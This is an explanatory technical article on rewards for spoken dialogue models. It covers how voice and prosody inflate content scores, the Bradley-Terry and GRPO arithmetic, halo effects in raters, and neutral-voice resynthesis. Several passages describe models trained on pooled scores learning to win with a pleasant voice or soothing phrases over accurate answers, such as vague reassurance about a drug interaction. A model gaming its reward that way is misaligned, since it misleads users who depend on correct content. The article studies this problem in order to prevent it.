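# Separating delivery from content in rewards for spoken dialogue models

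## How spoken replies are scored, and how delivery gets counted as content

A spoken dialogue model is an AI system that takes speech as input and answers in speech. Earlier voice assistants chained three programs: speech recognition turned the user's words into text, a language model wrote an answer, and a text-to-speech system read it aloud. According to *WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025), this chain was slow, passed errors from one program to the next, and lost whatever a transcript leaves out, such as a tremor in the user's voice. End-to-end models such as GPT-4o-audio and Moshi process the audio directly.

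Developers train and rank spoken dialogue models with scores that a listener or an automatic judge gives to each recorded reply as a whole. Because the score covers both the words and the voice, a pleasant or lively voice can raise the score of a reply with worse content. Training on such scores can then improve a model's voice while making its answers worse.

Content means what a reply says, as far as an accurate transcript preserves it. Delivery means how the reply sounds: voice, prosody, emotion, loudness, pace and recording quality. Prosody is the pitch, rhythm, stress, loudness and pausing of speech. A paralinguistic cue is information that the voice conveys and the words do not, such as frustration or hesitation. Using the transcript to separate content from delivery works well enough because judging each requires different evidence. Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026) point out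 in *SteerDuplex* that a grader with only the text can judge whether an answer addresses the task, but not its prosody or speaking rate. The transcript separates the two imperfectly, because "Nice work" has the same content whether the speaker is sincere or sneering, so this definition counts the insult as delivery.

### From recordings to rewards

The method for scoring spoken replies comes from text models, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it through work from 2017 to 2022. The method uses human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons to score replies. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores while keeping it close to its starting point.

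Comparisons of spoken replies look like those in *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which ranks voice models on Scale AI's chat platform. Occasionally during an ordinary conversation, a user gets two spoken replies from different models, listens to at least three seconds of each, and votes for one or declares a tie. Choosing between two replies in this way is called pairwise judging. The user then marks whether the losing model misheard, gave an insufficient response, or sounded worse. The ranking doesn't use these reasons, so a vote against a wrong answer counts the same as a vote against an ugly voice. Three seconds is enough to form an opinion of a voice but often too short to hear the full answer, though users also see a transcript of each reply. *Voice Showdown* controls for one feature of delivery by pairing only voices of the same gender, since a voice's gender can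 sway votes regardless of the model's quality.

Pointwise judging scores one reply alone, while pairwise judging compares two. Ji and colleagues built a set of 30,000 spoken dialogues with pointwise scores from 1 to 5. A reply gets 1 if its content is wrong, 3 if the content is right but the delivery is wrong, and 5 if both are right. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have an audio-language model, which takes speech as input, judge the replies instead. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, audited six automatic judges and found that pointwise and pairwise results are not interchangeable. For example, a bias towards louder clips appeared clearly in pairwise choices but only inconsistently in pointwise scores.

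Even an automatic judge can be too slow for training. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that transcribes both the user's speech and the reply, uses separate models to label emotion, sarcasm, age, gender and tone, and passes all of this as text to a language model, which returns a score from 1 to 5. Running all these steps for every practice reply was impractical, so the team used the judge's scores to train a single, faster reward model, then used that model to train the dialogue model.

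The training itself commonly uses an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each user turn, the dialogue model produces a group of several replies, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then turns the scores into advantages:

advantage of a reply = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a reply, where tokens are the small units of text and sound that the model produces. If a reply gets a positive advantage because of its voice, the update therefore makes its words more likely too.

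Some developers deliberately pool everything into one score. According to the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), the earlier S2 system learned from separate rewards for transcription accuracy, speech quality and similarity to the target speaker. Drama 3 learns from a single model of human preference, because the older rewards either penalized expressive speech or could not detect it. Pooling is a reasonable tradeoff in speech synthesis, where a script fixes the words in advance. A dialogue model chooses its own words, so a pooled score must also cover content, which leaves much more room for error.

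### The Bradley-Terry formula and a worked example

The usual way to fit a reward model to pairwise choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of winning, and the probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap grows. Developers fit the model by minimising the sum of −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) over all the training pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding ten points to every reply's reward changes none of the probabilities, because only the differences matter. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, train a reward model for spoken dialogue with this loss, and Gosai and colleagues rank voice models with the same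 formula.

Now suppose that listeners respond to both qualities, so that r = content + delivery. The following case is invented. A user asks whether two medicines are safe together. Reply A names the interaction and tells the user to check with a pharmacist, in a flat voice. Reply B offers vague reassurance in a warm and lively one. A is better on content by 1, and B is better on delivery by 1.5. Then

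r_A − r_B = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and sigmoid(−0.5) ≈ 0.38

so A, the better answer, wins only 38% of the time. With equal delivery the gap would be 1, and A would win 73% of the time.

The reward model in this example correctly predicts that most listeners prefer B, so it gives B the higher reward. GRPO then makes the problem worse by removing the size of B's lead. In a group of just these two replies, it subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1 whether B led by 0.5 or by 5. A narrow win on voice therefore pushes the model towards vague reassurance as strongly as a wide win would.

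Adding content and delivery together is a simplification, because the same tone can help in one conversation and hurt in another. But delivery plausibly contributes to the total, since Huo and colleagues found that listeners strongly prefer a neutral reading to a sad one when the words are identical.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

An obvious response is to collect more votes and let the reward model work out how much each quality matters. Write the reward with two weights:

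r = w_c × content + w_d × delivery

The trouble is that a vote records which reply won and not why. Suppose that in every training pair the reply with better content also has better delivery, by the same margin. The difference in reward is then (w_c + w_d) × margin. The votes determine the sum of the two weights and contain no information about how to split it. Three reward models with quite different weights would fit such data equally well:

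| Weight on content | Weight on delivery | Chance that A wins a training pair (A ahead by 1 on both) | Chance that A wins a new pair (A ahead by 1 on content, B ahead by 1 on delivery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

A million more pairs of the same kind would make the 88% estimate more precise but would not rule out any of the three rows. Distinguishing between the rows requires pairs in which one reply has better content and the other has better delivery.

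Statisticians call this an identification problem. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state that identification for text rewards requires every combination of the qualities that influence a preference to have some chance of appearing in the data. If two qualities always vary together, no method can use the votes alone to separate their effects.

In practice the correlation is strong but not perfect, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how a correlation like this affects reward models. They took text answers with separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preference labels from a fixed formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained reward models on the labels alone, varying how closely the two qualities were correlated, then tested the models on new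 pairs in which the more truthful answer was worse at following instructions. Accuracy on those pairs was 64.5% with no correlation in training and 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on new pairs that resembled the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen little sign of the problem. The dataset's natural correlation, 0.63, is already well within the harmful range.

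More data helps unless the qualities are perfectly correlated, but it helps slowly because few pairs show the qualities diverging. Evidence from outside language suggests that the improvement can be too small to notice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports simulated control tasks in which learned rewards predicted held-out preferences well but still produced poor behaviour, and larger datasets did not fix the problem.

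None of these experiments used speech, but reward models for speech use the same formula, and the correlation can easily arise in speech data. When a developer pairs replies from a polished system with replies from a weak one, the reply with better words will often have the better voice too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many of the winning replies in a dataset share a feature such as a polite tone, a Bradley-Terry model may give that feature more weight everywhere, even where it has no bearing on the answer. Lu and colleagues warn that when data ranges from noisy YouTube audio to studio recordings, a reward model may score the cleaner audio higher even though the dialogue is worse.

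A reward model that separates delivery from content incorrectly will also encounter replies that expose the error, because good words do not reliably come with a good voice. In *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a benchmark of Mandarin conversation, Qwen3-Omni met the standard for empathy in its words 98.8% of the time and in its voice 40.6% of the time. Two sizes of another model, VocalNet2, differed clearly in the quality of their words (3.92 against 4.46) but hardly at all in the quality of their voices (2.98 against 3.01). Reinforcement learning makes this error matter more, because it rewards any change that raises the score, including a change to the voice alone.

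### When delivery deserves credit

Removing the voice from the score altogether would be a mistake, because delivery is sometimes part of the answer. In one scenario from Ji and colleagues' data, a caller is crying after criticism from a boss. The right reply is slow and gentle. The same comforting sentences in a bright, brisk voice would sound like mockery, yet a transcript would show nothing wrong. Similarly, if a parent holding a sleeping baby asks the assistant to whisper the rest of a recipe, a reply at full volume fails the request even if every step is correct. Developers already test for such requests. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), for example, includes instructions to change volume, pace or pitch partway through a sentence.

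The user's tone of voice can also change what the reply should say. Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who says that the city is planning a new mall near their house. A cheerful reply about shops and restaurants fits if the user sounds happy, but if the user sounds angry, the reply should express sympathy and ask what worries them. *EchoMind* (2025), a benchmark for empathy, similarly presents emotionally neutral scripts in three vocal styles, so that only the voice reveals the speaker's state. Many questions call for the same response in any tone, and Yang and colleagues give the example of asking who the president of the United States is.

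A reward should credit delivery when it suits the user and the situation, or when it follows a request about how to speak. It should not let a nicer voice raise the content score, or give points for loudness, liveliness or studio polish regardless of context. Huo and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use "acoustic shortcut" to mean an easily detected cue that sways a judgment despite being irrelevant to the criterion, or that gets much more weight than human listeners give it. Comparing judges with listeners is sensible when the criterion is how good speech sounds, but it is too lenient for a content score, because listeners can also confuse delivery with content. If they mark down an accurate answer because the speaker sounds sad, a judge that agrees with them makes the same mistake. Listeners' judgments also depend on what they are asked. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational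 Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), the agent that sounds more like a real person is not always the one people would prefer to talk to.

### Three tests for a remedy

A remedy has to remove undeserved credit without also removing deserved credit. Three tests check for this, and a remedy can pass one and fail another.

The invariance test checks whether the content score stays the same when only the delivery changes. Suppose the accurate answer about the two medicines is recorded twice, once in a flat voice and once in a warm one. A grader who works from an accurate transcript gives both recordings the same content score and passes, though a mumbled recording may produce a faulty transcript. A judge that gives the warm recording 4 for content and the flat one 3 fails.

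The fit test checks whether the delivery score tracks what suits the user and the situation, rather than expressiveness in general. A scorer passes if it rates a cheerful voice highly for the user who is pleased about the mall and poorly for the user who is angry about it. It fails if it rates the livelier voice higher for both users. The test needs more than one situation because a scorer that always favours cheerfulness will score correctly when the user is happy. A reward based only on transcripts cannot pass because it has no delivery score.

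Under the trade-off test, the total reward should not let good delivery make up for worse content. The scale that Ji and colleagues use passes for plainly wrong answers, which get a 1 however good the voice is. It is too coarse to protect smaller differences in content, since a thorough answer in the wrong tone gets a 3 and a thinner but correct one in the right tone gets a 5. A weighted sum can fail the test even when its component scores are sound. *EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instructs its benchmark judge that "A perfect Audio cannot save a bad Content", but its training reward is a weighted sum of a content score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a delivery score of either 0 or 1. With both weights at 0.5, a reply that earns 4 out of 5 for content in a mismatched voice gets 0.4, while a reply that earns 1 out of 5 in a well-matched voice gets 0.6.

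## Rating the transcript and the recording separately

To keep the voice from influencing the content score, a developer can collect a separate score for each. Two panels can judge each reply, one reading the transcript and the other hearing the recording. Alternatively, a single listener can rate the words and the voice on separate scales. Using a single listener takes less work because one hearing produces both scores, but it works only if listeners can keep their opinion of the voice out of their score for the words.

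### The halo effect

Raters often give similar scores on criteria that should measure different things, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three causes. A rater may form a general impression and score everything to match it. One striking feature, such as a strong voice, may dominate the rater's judgment. Or the rater may be tired, or unclear about how the criteria differ.

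Scores for different qualities can be similar because the qualities themselves go together. Xi and Mollaun (2006), in *Investigating the Utility of Analytic Scoring for the TOEFL Academic Speaking Test*, studied an English test in which raters scored delivery, language use and topic development separately. The three scores for each task were highly correlated, though less so between delivery and topic development. People who speak English fluently probably also find it easier to develop a topic in English, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of it came from the raters.

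Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, report a result that is harder to explain this way. Their listeners rated the content and the sound quality of AI replies on separate sliders from 1 to 100, and the same synthetic voice spoke every reply. A sound rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a content rating 7.8 points higher, more than twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in the reply's length. The association held among ratings of the same clip, so differences in wording cannot explain it. The influence could still have run the other way, with listeners rating the sound higher because they liked the answer.

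Experiments that change only the sound show that it can affect how people judge the content. In *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz (2018) played people identical conference talks and radio interviews in good or poor audio, and people rated the research less favourably when the audio was poor. According to USC Today, the first experiment had 97 participants, who rated clips two or three minutes long. *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (Bild, Redman and colleagues, 2021) found that poor audio made people give a witness's evidence less weight even when the analysis controlled for their memory of the key facts, which suggests that missed words may not fully explain the effect.

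Telling listeners to ignore the voice is probably not enough. Brian Scholl, who co-wrote a 2025 study of how microphone quality affects judgments of speakers, told Scientific American that everyone knows these effects don't reflect the speaker, but perception works partly independently of that knowledge.

All of these experiments used damaged audio, whereas dialogue models usually produce clean audio. Schütze, Biberger and Reber (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Employability for Degraded Speech in Video-Mediated Job Interviews*, suggest that damage matters only beyond a certain point. They had 299 people rate AI-generated job candidates who gave nearly identical statements. Employability ratings were 6.4 points out of 100 lower with low-quality audio than with high-quality audio, but did not differ significantly between medium and high quality. A warm or lively voice could still create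 a halo effect in clean audio, but none of these experiments set out to test that.

Developers could also have each listener rate on only one scale. Eckes and Jin cite evidence that this may reduce the halo, but they note that it costs more and that the same feature can still sway every rater. A listener who scores only content still hears the voice, so having the content raters read a transcript is more reliable.

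### The same answers, read and heard

Reading removes the voice, but it also changes how people take in the words. In their main experiment, Broukhim and colleagues compared reading with listening directly. They drew 100 prompts from PRISM, a collection of live conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, and took two written answers to each. To cover a range of lengths, they chose a quarter of the prompts from those whose two answers differed most in length. They then used the text-to-speech model Kokoro to record all 200 answers in one neutral voice, and checked the clips for mispronunciations.

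They recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to read or listen. After an attention check, 94 remained. Each person judged 20 pairs of answers. Participants read or heard the two answers one after the other, scored each from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the numbers, and then chose a winner or a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end before they could replay it. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text.

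| | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 48 | 46 |
| Average number of ratings per answer | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Reliability of a single rating | .241 | .312 |
| Reliability of the panel's average | .738 | .806 |
| Rise in rating per standard deviation of length | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Median gap between ratings when a person named a winner | 34 points | 20 points |
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |

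Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from differences between raters. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For listeners, 9.2 ratings with r = .312 give a reliability of .81. A common rule of thumb calls reliability below .5 poor and above .75 good. By that rule, the reliability of a single rating is poor for both readers and listeners. The average of three or four ratings is moderately reliable, and the average of about nine has good reliability for listeners and nearly good reliability for readers. The difference in reliability between the two groups was not statistically significant.

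Both groups favoured longer answers, but readers did so more strongly. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners find it harder to use length as a sign of quality because they cannot skim an answer or see its size at a glance. Both groups also rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first, a recency effect, so a developer should randomise the order for both panels. If readers saw the answers side by side while listeners heard them in sequence, the recency effect could look like a difference between text and audio.

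### How much of the disagreement is noise

The two panels preferred the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, slightly more than the 50 expected by chance. Two panels that both read the answers would also disagree often, so the disagreements can't all be attributed to hearing the answers. The reliability figures above are for scores of single answers, and they partly reflect differences between prompts, since both answers to an easy prompt are good and both answers to a hard one are bad. A panel's preference depends instead on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, which can be small.

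Broukhim and colleagues measured this on 30 of the prompts by repeatedly splitting each panel at random into two halves. The halves chose the same winner only 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners. Full panels are less noisy, so if the rating gaps are roughly normally distributed, two full panels doing the same task would agree about 60% of the time. The figure for all 100 prompts may be higher, because ratings on these 30 were noisier than usual. With only 100 prompts, the 53% result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it cannot show by itself that listening changed anyone's preference.

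Other results from the experiment are better evidence. On average, listening did not shift preferences towards either answer, but a statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when the effect of listening could vary by prompt. Listening typically changed the gap between the two answers' ratings by about 13 points.

The winner also flipped far more often on prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, such as follow-up questions. The panels chose different winners on 68% of these 40 prompts, against 35% of the self-contained ones. Random error tends to push the flip rate towards 50% and no further, so 68% suggests that readers and listeners wanted different things. This evidence is tentative, since 40 coin flips would land at least this far from an even split about 4% of the time. Together, these results support the view that listening changes some preferences,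 but they don't show how many.

### Why subtraction does not isolate delivery

With scores from both panels, a developer might subtract the readers' score from the listeners' score and treat the remainder as a score for delivery. Writing out what each score contains shows the problem:

readers' score = content as read + noise

listeners' score = content as heard + delivery + noise

listeners' score − readers' score = (content as heard − content as read) + delivery + noise

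Subtracting the transcript rating from the recording rating would isolate delivery only if people judged words the same way whether they read or heard them, and if the noise were negligible. Broukhim and colleagues' experiment is a good check on the first condition because every listener heard the same neutral voice. The gap between the text and audio ratings therefore doesn't measure expressive delivery, yet it varied widely between prompts.

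The three prompts with the largest changes illustrate other causes. One user asked for an interesting fact about fish. Readers preferred an answer with three facts to one with a single fact, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58. Another user wanted something lighter to watch, and one of the two answers continued into invented dialogue. Readers could skip the extra text and scored the answers about equally, at 68 and 66. Listeners had to hear it and gave that answer 34, against 75 for the other.

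The third user asked for a six-month wrestling storyline. One answer told a more vivid story but crowned its champion after three months and then broke off. Readers marked it down heavily, but listeners preferred it, perhaps because a plot's structure is hard to check while listening for over a minute. Subtracting one rating from the other would show a large delivery effect in all three cases, although the voice was the same throughout.

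The difference in overall rating levels causes a similar error. Listeners scored answers about 6 points higher than readers did, so subtraction would give even a plain synthetic voice a bonus of about that size. Some of that bonus may reflect a real benefit of hearing a voice, but it has nothing to do with how expressive the voice is.

Subtraction also makes the noise worse, because the difference contains the errors of both panels while much of the real variation that they share cancels out. If the two sets of scores vary by similar amounts, then

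reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

The average of .738 and .806 is .772. If, for illustration, the readers' and listeners' scores correlate at .6, the difference between them has a reliability of (.772 − .6) / (1 − .6) = .43. More than half of the variation in the difference is then noise, even with nine people on each panel.

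Isolating delivery requires comparing recordings of the same words in different voices. Broukhim and colleagues did this in a smaller follow-up with three other voices.

### Words that suit listening

The gap between readers' and listeners' ratings is partly legitimate, because a good spoken answer often uses different words from a good written one. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had GPT-4 answer 80 questions. Three people judged each answer both as text and as synthetic speech, on scales from 0 to 2. Scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness hardly changed. The score for length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in audio, amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59, and ease of understanding from 1.84 to 1.77. The complaint was nearly always that the answer was too long or contained too much information.

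These results are only weak evidence that readers and listeners agree about the substance of an answer, though they may agree on narrow questions such as whether it is correct. Nearly every answer scored close to the maximum for relevance, helpfulness and correctness, which left little room for a difference to appear. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions on different prompts, as they did in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues.

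Cho and colleagues then collected 20,000 comparisons from people who heard both answers in full and never saw the text. They trained two language models, Falcon and OLMo, on these votes and also gave them instructions based on advice for radio writers, such as using simple sentences and avoiding lists. Listeners judged the resulting answers as good as or better than the original models' answers in about three quarters of comparisons. OLMo's answers shrank from an average of 211 words to 96. Falcon's grew slightly, from 45 words to 51, but became easier to read, so brevity alone does not explain the improvement.

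Word choice and length count as content, but people reading the transcript may judge them as they would written text. A reward based on these readers' scores could push a dialogue model towards answers that are tiring to hear. A developer could ask readers to imagine the answer spoken aloud, though Cho and colleagues did not test whether people can do this well.

### Separate rankings and reasons in Voice Showdown

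Scale AI's Voice Showdown ranks whole models twice, once on written replies to spoken prompts and once on spoken replies. As of March 2026, three models appeared in both rankings. GPT Realtime trailed Qwen 3 Omni by 125 points on written replies and by 38 on spoken ones.

The 87-point difference should not be attributed to GPT Realtime's voice, because the models produce new replies for each ranking, to different prompts and against different opponents. The replies can also differ in substance. Gosai and colleagues report that all three models answered in the wrong language far less often in writing than in speech.

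Formatting is a kind of delivery for written replies. Gosai and colleagues found that formatting such as headings and bullet points strongly influenced votes on written replies but had a much smaller effect on spoken ones, where users could see a transcript. After they adjusted for formatting and length, GPT Realtime trailed Qwen 3 Omni by 74 points on written replies and led by 15 on spoken ones. A panel that reads transcripts should therefore see plain text, or formatting will affect the content score in place of voice.

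The reasons users give after voting on spoken replies are more useful for diagnosis. Qwen 3 Omni lost mainly because of how it sounded, while 51% of the failures users recorded for GPT Realtime 1.5 were misheard prompts. Poor content accounted for 23% of failures on the first turn but 43% from the eleventh turn onwards, so a test of single questions would understate problems with content.

The halo effect also applies to these reasons, because users give them after hearing both voices and picking a winner. This is a problem for a developer who wants to use them to train separate reward models, with "sounded worse" for delivery and "insufficient response" for content. Users also explain only what was wrong with the loser, so if a reply wins on its voice despite having worse content, the reasons will not include the winner's faults.

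### How many raters, and at what cost

Broukhim and colleagues paid $12 an hour. At that rate and the average times above, one listener's judgment of a pair costs about 45 cents and one reader's about 26 cents. Nine listeners and nine readers would cost roughly $6.40 per pair, or about $129,000 for a dataset of 20,000 pairs like the one Cho and colleagues collected. One listener per pair would cost about $9,000. These figures leave out platform fees and rejected work.

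Broukhim and colleagues propose using an AI judge to decide how many human raters each pair of answers needs. When the judge gives two answers very different scores, people tend to agree with each other, so two raters can replace three. This saves a third of the cost on those pairs, but only about a fifth of the pairs in their data qualified, so the overall saving is about 7%.

Training a reward model may not require nine ratings per pair, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. The halo from an appealing voice doesn't cancel out, because it shifts scores in the same direction each time. Adding listeners doesn't fix this, since nine people who all like the same voice will agree on a content score that is wrong. If money is short, it is better to get content scores from a few readers per transcript than from many listeners per recording.

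### Results on the three tests

Using separate panels passes the invariance test if the transcripts are accurate and free of formatting, but having one listener rate on two scales probably doesn't. The experiments with poor audio show that sound can change people's opinion of identical words, and the 7.8-point link suggests that something similar happens when people rate AI replies.

The fit test is harder to pass because neither version automatically checks whether the voice suits the user. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, raters used the second slider to score clarity and naturalness, so a cheerful voice could score well even if the user was angry. It would be better to ask raters whether the voice suited the user at that moment, but they can answer only if they hear the user speak, and in that experiment they read the conversation. Users of Voice Showdown know their own mood,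 but the reason they can select is only that a model sounded worse.

Collecting two scores can make a reward pass the trade-off test, but the result depends on how the developer combines them. One rule that passes in principle is to use the voice only to break ties in the readers' ratings. This is risky with a small panel, because three readers can easily give two replies the same score when one is somewhat better. The worse reply would then win if it had the nicer voice.

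## Resynthesizing competing replies in one neutral voice

Reading a transcript keeps the voice out of the content score, but readers and listeners often prefer different answers. Neutral-voice resynthesis lets people listen while removing the difference between voices. A text-to-speech system speaks the transcripts of both replies in one voice, and people compare these recordings, so any preference should come from the words.

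### Preparing the recordings

The developer first transcribes both replies, usually with a speech recognizer. Recognizers make most of their errors on rare words. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, ran three recognizers on human recordings of audiobook sentences. Each missed 30% to 33% of very rare words, those that occur less than about once in three million words. The one they studied most closely missed only 1.5% of common words. Many names of drugs, people and places are rare, and an answer about two medicines is useless without their names. Running several recognizers helps, but all three missed the same 22% of the very rare words.

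A recognizer can also hide a mistake by transcribing the word the speaker should have said. Borodin and colleagues cite a study by Luo and Wan in which such corrections hid reading errors in synthetic Chinese news speech. Suppose a dialogue model garbles a drug's name and the user hears a different drug. If the recognizer transcribes the right name from context, the new recording will pronounce it correctly, and a dangerous answer will get a good score. Using the text that some dialogue models produce alongside their speech has the same flaw, because that text contains the intended words rather than the spoken ones.

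Someone therefore has to correct each transcript against the original audio. The guidelines in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), written to collect training data for a multilingual recognizer, are a good model. Under them, transcribers write exactly what the speaker said, leave grammatical mistakes alone, spell out numbers and mark sounds such as laughter with tags. Correction can be a lot of work. In *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of German interviews, it changed about 9% of the words in the automatic transcripts, and annotators added about four in five of the filled pauses, such as "äh". According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), recognizers often omit hesitations by design because transcripts are easier to read without them. Replies from a dialogue model probably need less correction than spontaneous human speech.

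Laughter and sighs are harder to handle. *Beyond Words* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper-D, a recognizer trained to label such sounds, which found 66% of laughs, 45% of sighs and 42% of cries. The paper's own model found 88%, 75% and 74%. Even with a complete transcript, the developer must decide whether the neutral voice should laugh. Including the laugh brings delivery back into the comparison, but without it a joke may sound like an insult. Because a laugh is part of how a reply sounds, it is more consistent to leave it out and credit it in a separate delivery score, although some replies will lose part of their meaning.

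Punctuation matters too, because text-to-speech systems use it to set pitch and pauses. "You took both" is a statement with a full stop and a question with a question mark. The person correcting the transcripts should punctuate both replies by the same rules, without knowing which model produced each one.

Synthesizing the speech can then introduce new errors. Borodin and colleagues found that Kokoro, the system Broukhim and colleagues used, got 4.7% of very rare words wrong in all four voices they tested. The figure fell to 1.7% when they excluded errors that might only be differences in spelling. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) traces other faults, including slurred words and unsuitable prosody, to flawed training data. Some systems also randomly reproduce background noise from their training recordings, so two clips in the same voice can still differ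 in delivery. Expressive systems are even riskier. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) reports that one of them, IndexTTS2, sometimes produced a very strong emotion unrelated to the context.

It is safer to use a system that produces the same audio from the same text every time, as Kokoro does, and to check every clip. When Broukhim and colleagues recorded the same answers in several voices, they transcribed each clip, compared the transcript with the original voice's, and had a person check any differences. Comparing two transcripts is better than comparing one with the script, because a recognizer that gets a word wrong in one clip will often get it wrong in the other, and the error then won't look like a difference between the voices.

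The developer then sets both clips to the same loudness and trims the silence at each end. Pauses inside a reply can stay if the system produced them from the text. The developer should not stretch the clips to the same duration, because length is part of content. Resynthesis also removes any delay before the original reply began. In Voice Showdown, Gosai and colleagues handle that delay by holding back the faster model until both are ready.

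None of these steps changes the wording, which can carry warmth by itself. "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" is still sympathetic in a flat voice. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested audio-language models on sentences in seven vocal styles. Every model named the same tone in all seven styles only for sentences with explicit emotion words, such as "I am really, really happy". Warm wording is content, so it belongs in the comparison, but resynthesis therefore cannot stop a model from winning votes with soothing phrases in place of an answer. Resynthesis may also be unfair to sympathetic replies, since kind words in a flat voice can sound insincere.

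### Playing the recordings and collecting choices

Some listeners should hear each pair in one order and the rest in the reverse order. A fixed correction for order would be unreliable because the bias doesn't always favor the same position. Broukhim and colleagues found an advantage for the second answer, while Gosai and colleagues found a slight advantage for the first.

Listeners should also hear the user's original speech before the replies, because the user's tone can change what a good reply should say. If the developer has to synthesize earlier turns, the user and the assistant should have different voices. Broukhim and colleagues tested this on 30 prompts. When listeners named a winner, they rated the two answers about 13 points further apart if they had heard the conversation in two voices instead of one. Careless raters may explain some of that difference, since 10 of the 22 people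 in the one-voice group gave everything nearly the same rating.

The instructions should ask which answer is better, not which assistant the listener would rather talk to. Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting ratings on a continuous scale instead of binary choices, because a developer can correct ratings for order effects afterwards but cannot do the same for choices. Ratings also show when one reply was only narrowly preferred.

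### How much the choice of voice matters

The clearest evidence that voice affects which of two identically worded replies people choose comes from Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. They took 120 turns that actors had improvised as customer-service representatives and checked the transcripts by hand. Six commercial text-to-speech systems then spoke the turns, using eight voices each. In each trial, a listener heard the caller's previous turn, then the same reply from two systems. Half the listeners chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would prefer to talk to. In the main study, 455 people made 13,649 judgments.

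Voices within a system varied about three-quarters as much as the systems did, with a ratio of standard deviations of 0.82 for human-likeness and 0.73 for preference. Some systems were much more consistent than others. For human-likeness, Google's eight voices hardly differed, while a Deepgram voice one standard deviation above Deepgram's average would beat an average Deepgram voice about 70% of the time.

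Listeners in both groups favoured faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses. More pitch variation made people more likely to prefer an agent but not more likely to judge it human, so sounding human is not enough reason for a developer to pick a voice. Girard and colleagues also tried three automatic scores that estimate how natural speech sounds, and none predicted preference. Two of them were higher for the clips that listeners found less human.

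These results justify removing differences between voices, but they don't show that one neutral voice is as good as another. A listener's opinion of a reply has roughly three parts:

opinion = quality of the words + appeal of the voice + how well the words suit the voice

When both replies use the same voice, its appeal adds the same amount to each and cancels out, but the third part, how well the voice suits the words, does not. A joke may fall flat in a solemn voice that suits a legal explanation. Girard and colleagues could not measure this because both agents in a trial always spoke the same words.

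Broukhim and colleagues provide some evidence in a follow-up. For 30 of their 100 prompts, they recorded the same pairs of answers in three more voices, which 48 new listeners rated. The table compares the new voices with the original voice and with readers on the same 30 prompts. The third column gives what they call the decision threshold, which is the average difference between a person's two ratings when that person named a winner.

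| Condition | Pitch variation, relative to the original voice | Average gap when naming a winner | Words per minute | Rise in rating per standard deviation of length | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | 41.4 | – | 5.3 | .147 |
| Original voice (Kokoro, female) | 1.00 | 29.3 | 158 | 4.7 | .285 |
| Kokoro, male | 1.47 | 28.1 | 144 | 1.8 | .226 |
| Chatterbox | 1.90 | 36.7 | 200 | 6.7 | .266 |
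| Qwen3-TTS Serena | 1.08 | 26.1 | 131 | 3.0 | .154 |

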